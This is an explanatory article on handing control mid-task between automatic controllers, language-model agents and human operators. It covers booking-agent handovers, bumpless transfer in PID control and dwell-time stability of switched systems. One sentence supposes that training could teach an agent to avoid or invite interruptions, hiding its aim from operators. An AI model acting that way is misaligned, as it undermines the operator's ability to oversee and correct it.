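# Handing control between an AI agent and a human operator in the middle of a task

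## What a handover is and what can go wrong in it

A handover is a change in who controls a task while the task is running. For example, a pilot switches on the autopilot at cruising height, a plant worker takes a valve off automatic and turns it by hand, or a user finishes a web form that her software assistant has half filled in. The task stays the same, but the new controller has to start in the middle, which causes problems. The heating may jump, a payment may go through after the user has pressed stop, or the new controller may act on information that was correct ten minutes ago but no longer is.

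The *operator* is the human who supervises an automatic system and can take over the task from it. A *takeover* moves control from the system to the operator, and a *handback* moves it from the operator to the system. Researchers on automated driving have sometimes used "takeover" and "handover" for the same thing. *Authority* is permission to affect the task. One party should hold it at a time, unless the designers meant it to be shared.

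A handover takes longer than flipping a switch. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) defines a transition as a process and describes it by what the driver and the car are actually doing, which may not be what they should be doing. It tracks who steers, who controls the speed and how much the driver monitors the road. A car that steers and brakes for itself can therefore be in any of three states, depending on whether the driver watches the road all the time, some of the time or not at all. The car's switches are in the same position in all three states, but a driver who was asleep will take over very differently from one who was watching.

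Much of the theory of smooth handovers comes from *feedback control*, in which a controller measures something, compares the measurement with a target (the *setpoint*), acts to reduce the difference, and measures again, as a thermostat does. A controller's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes and remembers into its next action. An engineer can write the policy as a formula, or a training process can produce it.

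A *language-model agent* is a newer kind of controller. A language model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop. In each round, the model reads the instruction and the record of the task so far, then writes out an action. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 such systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They counted a system as an agent only if, among other conditions, it worked over two or more steps and used tools to do things the model could not do alone.

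### A heated tank and a booked trip

In a steam-heated tank of liquid, either a controller or an operator can set the steam valve. An operator might bring the tank to 50 °C by hand, find that a half-open valve keeps it there, and then switch to automatic. The course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* simulate a nearly identical case, in which a heater stays at 50% power for 400 seconds before the controller comes on. The temperature is about right by then, but the controller's first output does not match the operator's 50%, because its integrator (a running total of past errors) holds no record of what the operator did. According to the notes, the controller can do the job, but "there is no acceptable way to turn it on". The mismatch causes a *bump*, a jump in the control signal or in the course of the task that comes only from the change of controller.

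Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, and watches it work. The agent buys the flight and reserves a room. Then the user learns that her meeting will run a day longer, so she interrupts, takes over the browser, changes the return flight herself and hands the browser back. The agent still has to change the hotel booking, but its plan assumes three nights.

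Companies already offer agents for this. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes another that clicks, types and fills in forms in a side panel while the user watches. In OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent works on a remote computer and can carry on after the user has closed her own. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights on people's behalf. A traveller on that airline has to buy the ticket herself, so the task includes a handover from the start.

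### Three things that have to agree

When control changes hands, the new controller inherits a *world state*, such as the temperature of the tank or the seats and rooms the agent has reserved. The agent also has a *controller state*, which is whatever it has kept from the past and will use to choose its next action. This may be one or two numbers for the tank's controller, while for the booking agent it is a plan and a transcript of pages read and buttons clicked. The operator has an understanding of both states, good or bad, and a handover goes well when that understanding and the two states all agree.

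*Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that pick up interrupted work from other agents, uses separate notation for the world state and the memory. The state $s_t$ is the condition of the repository (the project's files) at the moment of interruption, and the trajectory $\tau_{\le t}$ is the series of commands, edits, observations and test results that led to it. The successor gets the whole repository but only a selection or summary of the trajectory. A strong successor may finish the task without the predecessor's record, but it must first reconstruct the information it lacks. A weak one may fail even after a good handoff.

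For linear controllers the mismatch has an exact form. Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, consider a plant (the thing under control) and a controller that waits while another one works. Write $\xi$ for the state of the plant and the waiting controller together, and $\xi_{id}$ for the value $\xi$ would have had if the waiting controller had been in charge all along. At the switching time $t_s$ the two differ by $\Delta\xi = \xi_{id}(t_s) - \xi(t_s)$. From then on the gap between the ideal course and the actual one is

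$$\xi_{tr}(t) = \Phi(t, t_s)\,\Delta\xi,$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ describes how the plant and its new controller carry a starting state forward in time. If $\Delta\xi$ is zero, there is no disturbance. It is usually not zero, because the waiting controller's memory developed without any influence on the plant, and Yamé and Kinnaert identify this as the main cause of the *handover transient*, the period after a switch in which control is worse than usual.

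This also shows why looking at the valve isn't enough to judge the handover. The tank may be fine even if the valve jumps at the switch, as long as the new controller would have moved the valve to that position anyway. The temperature may also swing after a switch with no jump, because some other part of the controller's memory was wrong.

The operator's understanding is also a kind of memory, and it takes time to build. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw readings. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system at once doesn't have that time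 and must decide on minimal information. A traveller who closed her laptop at lunch and comes back to an agent stuck on a payment form is in the same position.

Most handover failures are a disagreement between two of the three. (Who holds authority counts here as part of the controller state, since automatic systems commonly store it as a mode.)

| Failure | What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
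| A jump at the switch | Controller state and world state | The tank's controller comes on with a memory that does not fit a half-open valve |
| Mode confusion | Operator's understanding and controller state | The user waits for the agent while the agent waits for the user |
| An action that lands after the stop | Operator's understanding and world state | The user presses stop, and the airline takes the payment anyway |
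| A takeover with too little knowledge | Operator's understanding and world state | The user books a room without knowing that the agent has booked one |
| Work that serves an old goal | Controller state and operator's understanding | The agent goes on planning three nights when the user wants four |
| A stale handback | Controller state and world state | The agent plans around a return flight that the user has changed |

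Repeated switching and learned policies fit the scheme less neatly. A small mismatch may fade harmlessly, but if control changes again before it does, the next mismatch adds to it, so the timing of the switches matters as well as the size of each mismatch. A policy trained only on its own uninterrupted runs may encounter, after a handback, a combination of memory and world state that never came up in training. Training might also teach an agent to avoid or invite interruptions. The operator would then be wrong about the agent's aim, which is part of its policy rather than its memory of the task.

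### Pausing, interrupting, taking over and cancelling

Sources use "interruption" to mean different things. Feng and colleagues use it for any pause or stop, while other researchers use it for a new message from the user. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference for programmers who manage agent tasks, lists an "interrupted state" in which the task is waiting for information. The options themselves are easier to tell apart. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post for a product that the company has since replaced, says users could pause a task, interrupt it with new instructions, take over the browser, or stop the task for good and receive partial results.

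In a **pause**, the agent stops acting and keeps its controller state. The user can ask for a pause, or the agent can start one because it needs a sign-in, a missing detail or a confirmation. OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment. The agent can sometimes end a pause as well. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the older product could in some cases go ahead after asking for feedback and receiving none. Conditions can change during a pause; the tank goes on warming or cooling, and a fare may expire. A moving car can hardly pause at all. Lu and colleagues note that when neither the driver nor the automation is in control, the automation may attempt a pre-programmed manoeuvre to reduce the risk.

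An **interruption with a new instruction**, such as a new setpoint for the tank, comes from the operator and leaves the agent in control. It is not strictly a handover, but it causes the same trouble because the agent continues with a memory built up for a different request. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, distinguish additions to a request, revisions of a mistaken one, and retractions of some detail. They tested these on six language models with 165 web tasks, by default delivering the message 60% of the way through an uninterrupted run. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 and the best of the six at additions, achieved the amended goal in about 55% of the addition tasks within 30 further actions. The comparison runs never received the amendment, so that figure mixes the difficulty of the tasks with the difficulty of changing course. The revision results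 are easier to interpret because most models almost never succeeded without the correction.

Even after a new instruction reaches the model, text or actions produced under the old one may still be on their way to the application. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as the permission to publish output or install state for the current run. When an instruction changes, the paper's system first revokes the old run's authority, so that text or actions waiting in a buffer can no longer reach the application.

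In a **full takeover**, the operator acts on the task directly. Again, either party can start it. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT agent that gets stuck asks the user to take over its browser, and a user who wants the browser can ask for a link to it. Lu and colleagues classify drivers' takeovers by which party starts them and by whether the driver chooses to take over or has to.

The memory problem returns when the user hands control back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, for the withdrawn product, explains that the system captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which helped to protect passwords. When the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from its earlier workflow state. The privacy rule was sensible, but it meant that the agent had not seen the user make her changes and could at best see the screen as she had left it. If the Lisbon traveller changed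 her flight and then went back to the hotel page, the screen might not show the new date.

A **cancellation** is final. Google Cloud lists "cancelled" as a terminal state, and Corti, an AI vendor whose documentation uses similar task states, specifies that nobody can resume a terminal task. The operator cancels a task, while an agent that cannot continue reports it as failed or rejected, which are also terminal states. Cancelling a task does not undo what the agent has already done, so a hotel room it reserved remains reserved. It is also unclear what should happen to a step in progress when the user presses a stop button. Feng and colleagues mention aborting the step at once and finishing it as possible answers, and they add that designers still have to work out how to roll actions back safely after a takeover.

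### How far the tank resembles the agent

The comparison holds in two important respects. Both controllers have memory, and both act on something that keeps its state. Hot liquid stays hot for a while after the valve closes, and a form the agent has submitted stays submitted. So the main lesson from the tank, that an idle controller needs a memory consistent with what the active one has been doing, probably applies to agents as well.

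How to achieve this is less clear. An engineer with a model of the tank can calculate the memory that its controller ought to have, and no formula gives the transcript that a booking agent ought to have after its user has spent five minutes in the browser. (There is some compensation: the transcript is text, so the user can just write that she has moved the flight to Friday. Nobody can explain anything to an integrator.)

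The actions also differ. A valve can be anywhere between shut and open, so a bump can be made smaller, whereas an agent either clicks "buy" or doesn't. Yamé and Kinnaert point out that defining bumpless transfer as a continuous signal already doesn't work for controllers that operate in discrete time steps. They prefer to ask whether the system still performs well after the switch, a question that also makes sense for a booking agent.

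The largest difference is in what happens to mistakes. In a stable loop the matrix $\Phi$ shrinks towards zero over time, so the effect of a bad handover on the tank fades even if nobody corrects it. If a bad handover leaves an agent's user with two hotel bookings, both remain until someone cancels one. Some of an agent's actions also have a *commit point*, after which the party that started the action can no longer withdraw it. Once the purchase of a non-refundable fare has passed that point, good control afterwards will not get the money back.

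## Switching a simple controller without a jump

Most automatic control in industry uses the *PID controller* or its simpler relative, the *proportional-integral* (PI) controller. A PI controller computes its output $u$ (for the tank, the valve opening in percent) from the error $e$, which is the setpoint minus the measured temperature:

$$u = K_p e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K_p}{T_i}\,e.$$

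The gain $K_p$ sets how strongly the valve responds to the present error, and the integral time $T_i$ sets how slowly the *integral term* $I$ builds up. $I$ is the controller's memory. The proportional part, $K_p e$, depends only on the error right now, so whatever the controller carries over from the past is in $I$. It can't do without that memory, because once the tank reaches its setpoint the error is zero and $I$ alone has to hold the valve open. (A PID controller adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the measurement is changing. The switching problem is much the same with or without it.)

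### The tank with its valve at 40%

Suppose the setpoint is 50 °C, but the operator has been holding the valve at 40% by hand and the tank has settled at 45 °C. The controller has $K_p = 2$ percentage points per degree and $T_i = 50$ seconds. Each extra percentage point of valve opening eventually warms the tank by 0.5 °C, and the tank completes about 63% of any resulting temperature change in the first 50 seconds.

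The operator now switches to automatic. The error is 5 degrees, so the proportional part is 10%, and the rest of the output is whatever $I$ happens to be.

If the controller has been off, with $I = 0$, its output starts at 10%. The valve drops from 40% to 10% although the tank is already too cold, and the temperature falls to about 40.6 °C before the integral term grows enough to reverse the fall.

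Leaving the controller running in the background with its output disconnected causes the opposite problem. $I$ grows at $(2/50) \times 5 = 0.2$ points per second and reaches 120 after 600 seconds. The output is then 130%, which the valve limits to 100%. The tank is bound to get too hot, because $I$ has to fall to 50 (the opening that holds the tank at 50 °C) and it falls only while the temperature is above the setpoint. Losing those 70 points takes at least 1,750 degree-seconds above the setpoint, for example ten degrees for about three minutes.

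Setting $I = 40 - 10 = 30$ at the moment of the switch gives an output of 40%, so the valve doesn't move. $I$ then rises at 0.2 points per second, and the tank warms to 50 °C without overshooting.

This calculation is standard practice. In *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, a post for the International Society of Automation, McMillan sets the bias equal to the manual output minus the gain times the error ($b = mo - K_c e$). According to *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, a manual page for Rockwell Automation's industrial controllers, the software calculates the required integral value automatically, or adjusts a fixed bias if the controller has no integral term.

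Taking over from the controller is easier, at least as far as the valve is concerned, because the system holds the last automatic output until the operator changes it.

Smoothing the valve signal with a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and damps quick ones, would not keep the tank warm if the memory were left unchanged. With $I = 0$, the valve would still move towards 10%, only more slowly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* that the filter also adds a lag, which makes the transient worse.

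### Keeping the memory right while the controller waits

Calculating $I$ once, at the switch, works if the software catches the switch. The alternative is *tracking*, which keeps the idle controller's memory consistent with the operator's actions the whole time. It adds a correction to the rate at which $I$ changes:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K_p}{T_i}\,e + \frac{u_{\text{applied}} - u}{T_t}.$$

Here $u_{\text{applied}}$ is the valve's actual opening, $u$ is the opening the idle controller computes, and the tracking time $T_t$ sets how quickly the gap between them closes. If $I$ starts at 0, the gap is initially 30 points. With $T_t = 5$ seconds, the correction initially raises $I$ at 6 points per second, and the computed output nearly stops changing within half a minute.

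It stops at 41% rather than 40% because the ordinary integration is still running and adds 0.2 points per second. $I$ settles only when the correction subtracts the same amount, which requires $(40 - u)/5 = -0.2$, or $u = 41$. When the operator switches, the valve jumps by 1 point. In general the jump is $T_t (K_p/T_i)\,e$. A designer can remove it by turning off the ordinary integration while the controller is idle, or shrink it by shortening $T_t$. A 1-point jump hardly matters on a steam valve, but with $T_t = 50$ seconds it would be 10 points.

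Once the controller has taken over, $u_{\text{applied}}$ and $u$ are equal and the correction is zero, so the tracking loop can stay connected. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* connects a simulated controller this way. A hand-set signal brings the process to its target value of 40, and the controller takes over after 150 seconds. The output stays on target with tracking, but without it there is a transient so large that MathWorks plots it on an axis running to 600, compared with 50 for the run with tracking.

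### Storing the output instead of the integral

A digital controller can avoid most of this by storing something else. In the *incremental form*, each update computes a change to the previous output:

$$u_k = u_{k-1} + K_p(e_k - e_{k-1}) + \frac{K_p}{T_i}\,T_s\,e_k,$$

where $T_s$ is the time between updates. The integral term no longer exists as a separate number, since the last output does its job. While the operator has the valve, the software writes the operator's 40% into $u_{k-1}$. With one update per second, the first automatic output is $40 + 2(5-5) + 0.2 = 40.2\%$.

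*Reference Implementation of the PID Controller* (Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in its published code partly because it needs no special check at a switch. This works as long as the controller keeps updating while it is not controlling the valve, because the formula also uses a stored value of the previous error, $e_{k-1}$. If the controller was not running and $e_{k-1}$ is still zero, the first update adds $2 \times (5 - 0) = 10$ points and the valve jumps to 50.2%. The manual-to-automatic example in the teaching notebook *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* has a controller with this flaw. The notebook's final version skips the first update and takes the setpoint out of the proportional part. The code by Sundström and colleagues avoids the problem by updating the stored proportional value on every cycle, in both manual and automatic mode.

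Their code no longer ensures a smooth switch when a controller has no integral action, because it starts each update from a fixed bias, wherever the operator left the valve. Rockwell's software adjusts the bias to match the valve position. This avoids the jump, but a purely proportional controller usually settles some distance from its setpoint, and that distance then depends on what the operator was doing before the switch.

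### Windup

The integral term that reached 120 while the operator held the valve is an example of *windup*, in which a controller keeps accumulating an error that its output can't correct. Windup also happens without an operator. This tank can't get hotter than 75 °C, even with the valve fully open. Suppose somebody enters a setpoint of 80. The tank levels off at 75, the error stays at 5 degrees, and in ten minutes $I$ grows by 120 points that the valve can't deliver. If the setpoint is then lowered to 70, the proportional part falls by 20 points, which leaves an excess of 100. $I$ falls by 0.2 points per second, so the valve stays fully open for another 500 seconds while the tank is too hot.

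The tracking formula also fixes this, with the valve's real limit as $u_{\text{applied}}$. The excess never goes above 1 point, and the valve starts to close as soon as the setpoint changes. Sala's (2023) lecture slides, *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, use one formula for all these cases. Engineers call it anti-windup when the valve has hit a limit, and bumpless transfer when an operator is controlling the valve or a controller is on standby.

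Other remedies include *clamping*, which stops the stored output at the valve's limit, and *conditional integration*, which switches the integration off while the valve is at its limit. Sundström and colleagues consider both tracking and clamping satisfactory in practice, and use clamping because it has nothing to tune. For tracking, the usual rule of thumb for a PI controller is $T_t = T_i$. In simulations where a temporary disturbance pushed the actuator to its limit, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-Windup in PID Control* that the best $T_t$ was always shorter than $T_i$. When the controller's output was only slightly beyond the actuator's limit, it was best to remove the whole excess in a single update. The paper also cites an older finding that too short a tracking time can make performance much worse, so shortening $T_t$ isn't safe for every loop.

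For a handover, $u_{\text{applied}}$ should come from a sensor on the valve. The software's last command may not match the valve's actual position, and a controller relying on that command would then track the wrong value. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* gives the examples of a valve stem that sticks and an operator who resets the mechanism by hand.

### Two meanings of "bumpless"

McMillan's post answers a question from Hrankowsky, a consultant engineer at a drug company, who had found his colleagues using "bumpless" in two ways. In both, the valve doesn't jump at the switch. By his estimate, 99% of people also expected the setpoint to move to the current measurement, so that the controller does nothing until something changes. The other 1% expected the controller to keep its setpoint and start correcting the existing error at once.

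Under both meanings, the tank's controller switches without a bump. The majority meaning changes the setpoint from 50 to 45 °C. The error becomes zero, $I$ becomes 40, and the valve stays at 40% indefinitely, so the tank never reaches 50 °C. Under the minority meaning, the setpoint remains 50 °C, $I$ is 30, and the valve starts opening at 12 percentage points per minute, which eventually heats the tank to 50 °C.

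McMillan thinks every loop needs a transfer without a jump, whatever the setpoint. He treats *set-point tracking* (moving the setpoint to the measurement during manual control) as a separate option, chosen to suit the process and its operators. Tracking can make heating faster. If the setpoint has tracked to 45 and an automatic sequence then raises it to 50, the proportional part adds 10 points at once and the valve goes straight to 50%. This jump is caused by the new setpoint, not the change of controller. McMillan warns that such a step can disturb other equipment on the same steam supply and worry operators even when it does no harm. He suggests limiting how fast the valve may move.

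### Controllers with more than one number to remember

For a PI controller, the requirement that the output equal 40% settles the matter, since only one value of $I$ satisfies it. Larger controllers have a memory $x$ made up of several numbers. In the linear case they update it and compute their output by

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B y_k, \qquad u_k = C x_k + D y_k,$$

where $y_k$ stands for the measurements and the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ define the controller. Many different values of $x$ may give the right output at the switch and then send the valve in different directions a second later. Matching the present output is not enough to choose between them.

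One answer is to use the past. The designer supposes that the new controller had been in charge all along, and looks for the memory that would have made it respond to the real measurements with the real actions. Grapentin, Hans and Raisch (2025), in *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines*, do this for a turbine with two controllers, one that extracts as much power as possible and one that follows a power target from the grid. When the software switches at step $k$, it solves

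$$\min_{x_{k-1},\,\hat u,\,\hat y}\ \|\hat u - u_{k-1}\|^2 + \|\hat y - y_{k-1}\|^2$$

subject to $\hat u = C x_{k-1} + D\hat y$ and $x_k = A x_{k-1} + B\hat y$. The hats mark the new controller's hypothetical past, and $u_{k-1}$ and $y_{k-1}$ are what really happened. (The two controllers work with deviations from different operating points, which this version leaves out.) It is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution, so the software can solve it on the spot. For the tank it gives $I = 30$, plus one update's worth of integration. The same rule applies in principle to neural networks with memory, where the solution is harder to find.

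Grapentin and colleagues tested the method in a detailed simulation of a 3.4-megawatt turbine. As the wind dropped, the controllers switched several times in ten seconds, with no large jumps in blade angle or generator torque. They report no run without the method, so it isn't clear how much of the smoothness is due to it. The method also uses only one step of history. When a controller has many memory numbers and only two outputs, many different sets of those numbers can fit a single step perfectly. A longer history would narrow the choice.

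Cheong and Safonov (2008), in *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls*, choose among the possible memories differently. They split the controller into slow-changing and fast-changing parts, set the fast part's memory to zero, and give the slow part whatever value makes the output continuous. The valve signal then doesn't jump at the switch or swing quickly just after it. In one of their simulations, they switch after two seconds from a controller that can't stabilise the plant to one that can. The reset removes a large spike that the control signal otherwise has at the switch.

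Some controllers keep an explicit estimate of the process as their memory. In *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, Herbst (2016) starts this estimate from the last measurement and the last control signal, and sets the estimated disturbance to the value that keeps the control signal constant. He assumes that the process is steady and at its setpoint at the switch. The tank at 45 °C would meet only one of these two conditions.

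A separate tracking loop for each idle controller becomes cumbersome when there are many controllers. Yamé and Kinnaert rewrite all of them to share one memory, which the measurements and the real plant input keep up to date. The controllers then differ only in how they compute an output from that memory, so no idle controller has a separate memory that can become outdated.

### From matching the valve to judging the temperature

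Much of this work descends from the *conditioning technique* of Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte (1987), a general method for handling any discrepancy between a controller's output and what the process receives, whether a valve limit or a person causes it. Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996), in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, explain it through the *realizable reference*, the setpoint that would have led the controller to produce the action actually applied. The controller then updates its memory as though that had been the setpoint.

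In the tank, with $I = 0$ and the valve at 40%, the realizable reference is 65 °C, because $2 \times (65 - 45) = 40$. Integrating the error from this reference raises $I$, which lowers the reference until it settles at 45 °C with $I = 40$. For a PI controller, this is equivalent to tracking with $T_t = T_i$. When the operator switches to automatic, the controller uses the true setpoint of 50 °C again, and the valve steps from 40% to 50%.

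So a founding method of bumpless transfer can produce a 10-point jump. The jump is reasonable because the controller responds as if it had been holding the tank at 45 °C and somebody had just raised the setpoint to 50, a situation its designer tuned it for. Peng and colleagues called this "conditioned transfer" and recommended conditioning as the anti-windup method for most uses, except where the valve's limits are very tight. The simulations by Caparroz and colleagues favour shorter tracking times, but they measured recovery from disturbances rather than the response to a new setpoint, so the two recommendations may suit different jobs.

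The calculation of the realizable reference divides by $K_p$. A controller whose output doesn't respond immediately to its setpoint has nothing to divide by, and the basic method fails. Turner and Walker (2000), in *Linear quadratic bumpless transfer*, avoid this by treating the idle controller as a thing to be controlled. While it waits, they feed it an artificial input $\alpha$ in place of the real error $e$, and choose $\alpha$ to minimise

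$$J = \int \left[(\hat u - u)^{\top} W_u (\hat u - u) + (\alpha - e)^{\top} W_e (\alpha - e)\right] dt.$$

The first term penalises a difference between the idle controller's output $\hat u$ and the active one $u$. The second penalises a difference between the artificial input $\alpha$ and the real error, because the real error replaces $\alpha$ at the switch and a large difference would also cause a jump. The weights $W_u$ and $W_e$ set the balance between the two terms. Over a long wait, the solution becomes a fixed feedback rule, which the designer gets by solving a Riccati matrix equation in advance. In some cases, this rule reduces to the conditioning formulas.

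The two terms can't always both reach zero. Zheng, Başar and Bentsman (2009), in *Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty*, note that a perfectly smooth switch from a steady state requires both controllers to have the same input and output, which is impossible if they would respond differently to the same constant error. In the tank example, an operator can leave the temperature 5 degrees short for an hour with the valve at 40%, but a PI controller can't hold the valve there because its integral term would keep rising. Designers therefore usually settle for matching the outputs.

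*Steady-state bumpless transfer under controller uncertainty using the state/output feedback topology* reports several industrial applications of Turner and Walker's method where the idle controller's output did not converge to the active one's, and the plant output jumped after the switch. The cause was a mismatch between the idle controller's design and how it actually ran. Zheng and colleagues mention programming errors, varying update times and undocumented old controllers. Feedback hides such differences in normal operation, so they may go unnoticed until somebody tries to switch. The remedy is an extra integral loop that compares the idle controller's actual output with the target and removes the remaining gap.

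Zaccarian and Teel (2005), in *The L(2) (l(2)) bumpless transfer problem for linear plants*, moved the test from the control signal to the plant. As Suyama and Sebe (2020), in *Initial state design for suppressing undesirable effects of controller switches*, describe it, they choose the new controller's starting state to minimise the $L_2$ norm of the error between the plant's output and the desired signal,

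$$\|y - r\|_2 = \left(\int_{t_s}^{\infty} |y(t) - r(t)|^2\,dt\right)^{1/2},$$

where $t_s$ is the switching time. A brief valve movement counts for nothing in itself, and a long stretch at the wrong temperature counts for a lot.

For the tank, which switch is better depends on the test. With $I = 30$ the valve doesn't jump, and the tank takes about 150 seconds to come within one degree of its setpoint. With $I = 40$, the value from conditioning, the valve jumps by 10 points and the tank takes about 80 seconds. The integral of the squared error is roughly 1,560 for the smooth switch and 625 for the one with the jump. The jump is better for heating the tank, but the smooth switch may still be the right choice if a sudden draw of steam would upset the rest of the plant. Measuring only the tank's temperature would not reveal that disturbance.

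Cheong and Safonov list Zaccarian and Teel's method among those that need an explicit model of the plant, and *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) says that such methods usually need a precise one. Yamé and Kinnaert explain that each controller contains a copy of the plant's dynamics, so the method may fail if the model is poor or if the plant behaves differently in different operating ranges. Conditioning, Turner and Walker's optimisation and the slow-fast split use only the controllers' equations. The least-squares matching on the wind turbine does too, except that its operating points come from a model of the turbine. These are the realistic options when nobody has modelled the plant well.

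Suyama and Sebe's own method also uses a plant model, but it compares the plant's response after the switch with what the response would have been without the switch. This suits planned maintenance on a steady process. They acknowledge that it doesn't suit a plant that has to follow a particular setpoint, because the plant may not have been following the setpoint under the old controller either.

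### What a smooth switch does not guarantee

Bumpless transfer does not check whether the setpoint is correct. If somebody has typed 80 °C instead of 50, a controller with a perfectly matched memory will still start at 40% and smoothly open the valve until the tank is as hot as it can get. Set-point tracking prevents this but creates another danger, because the controller will then hold 45 °C until the operator realizes that it is not heading for 50.

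The method also does not check whether the switch was a good decision. The operator may have been holding the valve at 40% because of a leak further down the pipe. The tracking loop copies the valve position but has no information about the leak, so within five minutes of the switch the controller may have opened the valve well above 40%.

Stability is also a separate question. A matched memory gives the new controller a good starting point, but its gains determine what it does next. If the gains are wrong for the plant, the oscillation starts from a smaller disturbance but still grows. Turner and Walker assume that each controller can stabilise the plant on its own. *On Controller Initialization in multivariable Switching* points out that even this does not guarantee that the whole system is stable under arbitrary switching, and some pairs of individually stable loops become unstable when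 control passes back and forth between them at the wrong moments.

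## Why repeated switching can make a stable task unstable

Suppose a controller has to keep two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, near zero, and two controllers are available. Under the first, the state $x = (x_1, x_2)$ changes according to $\dot x = A_1 x$, and under the second according to $\dot x = A_2 x$, where

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -10 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 10 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

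Either controller keeps the task stable on its own. The state circles the origin about once every two seconds, and the −0.1 terms damp it, so its swings halve roughly every seven seconds.

The circles are actually ellipses. Under the first controller they are about three times as long in the $x_2$ direction as in the $x_1$ direction, and under the second it's the other way round. If the state starts at $(1, 0)$ under the first controller, it reaches $(0, -3.0)$ after a quarter turn, which takes about 0.5 seconds. If the first controller stayed on, the next quarter turn would bring the state back in to $(-0.9, 0)$. If the second controller takes over instead, the state moves out to about $(-9, 0)$. Each further switch after a quarter turn triples the distance again, and within five seconds the state is about 60,000 times its starting distance from zero.

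Tracking can't prevent this, because the instability comes from the timing of the switches and can occur even when neither controller has a memory. TalTech's *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a set of university slides, includes an exercise on stabilising a system that uses the same pair of matrices multiplied by ten and changes controller whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes sign. Swapping the two controllers would make it stable, because each would then act only while its ellipse is bringing the state inwards. The state would shrink by a factor of 3.3 every quarter turn, much faster than under either controller alone.

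The effect doesn't depend on such lopsided matrices. Paxman and Vinnicombe, in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems* (2003), give an example with one plant, which behaves like a weight on a lightly damped spring, and two controllers that differ only in their gain, 2 or 4. The higher gain acts like a stiffer spring. The system switches to the higher gain when the weight is furthest from the centre and back to the lower gain when it is moving fastest. Each half swing then adds more energy than the damping removes, so the swings grow by about a tenth.

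### Waiting between switches

One remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum wait between switches. To work out how long it should be, give each controller its own measure of energy, a quantity that always falls while that controller is in charge. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced this approach under the name multiple Lyapunov functions. For the two matrices above, suitable measures are

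$$V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2.$$

The measures $V_1$ and $V_2$ each decay at the rate $\lambda = 0.2$ per second under their own controllers. A switch changes which measure applies, and the new one can be larger. At $(0, -3)$, for instance, $V_1$ is 9 and $V_2$ is 90. This ratio, $\mu = 10$, is the largest possible.

If the controllers wait $\tau$ seconds between switches, then each wait and the switch after it multiply the energy by at most $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$. This is less than 1 when

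$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda} = \frac{2.303}{0.2} \approx 11.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

Waiting longer than 11.5 seconds between switches keeps the task stable, whatever the timing of the switches. A shorter wait may or may not. Switching every half turn, about once a second, is harmless here because the state returns to the same line through the origin, slightly closer in. Switching every three quarters of a turn, or 1.5 seconds, makes it diverge again. In this example, 11.5 seconds is nearly the true limit, since switching every 11.42 seconds still makes the state grow by just under 1% per switch. For other systems, the formula can give a much longer wait than necessary, and *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) derives tighter bounds for tasks like this one, with two controllers and two numbers to control.

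If a single energy measure falls under both controllers, $\mu$ is 1 and the required wait is zero. Engineers call such a measure a *common Lyapunov function*, and any switching pattern is safe when one exists. The two matrices above can't have one, because switching between them can make the state diverge.

The wait doesn't have to hold for every single switch. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), allow occasional quick switches as long as the number of switches $N$ in any period of length $t$ satisfies

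$$N \le N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ is an allowance for bursts. Putting this into the energy calculation gives

$$V(t) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{-(\lambda - \ln\mu/\tau)\,t}\, V(0),$$

which still goes to zero if $\tau$ exceeds 11.5 seconds. The allowance isn't free. With $N_0 = 2$ and $\mu = 10$, the energy bound is a hundred times higher, and a plant could suffer damage long before the state settles.

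Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003) point out another disadvantage of a fixed dwell time. A controller that turns out to be bad has to stay active until the time is up, and performance may become unacceptable in the meantime. In a nonlinear process, the state may even become infinite before the next permitted switch.

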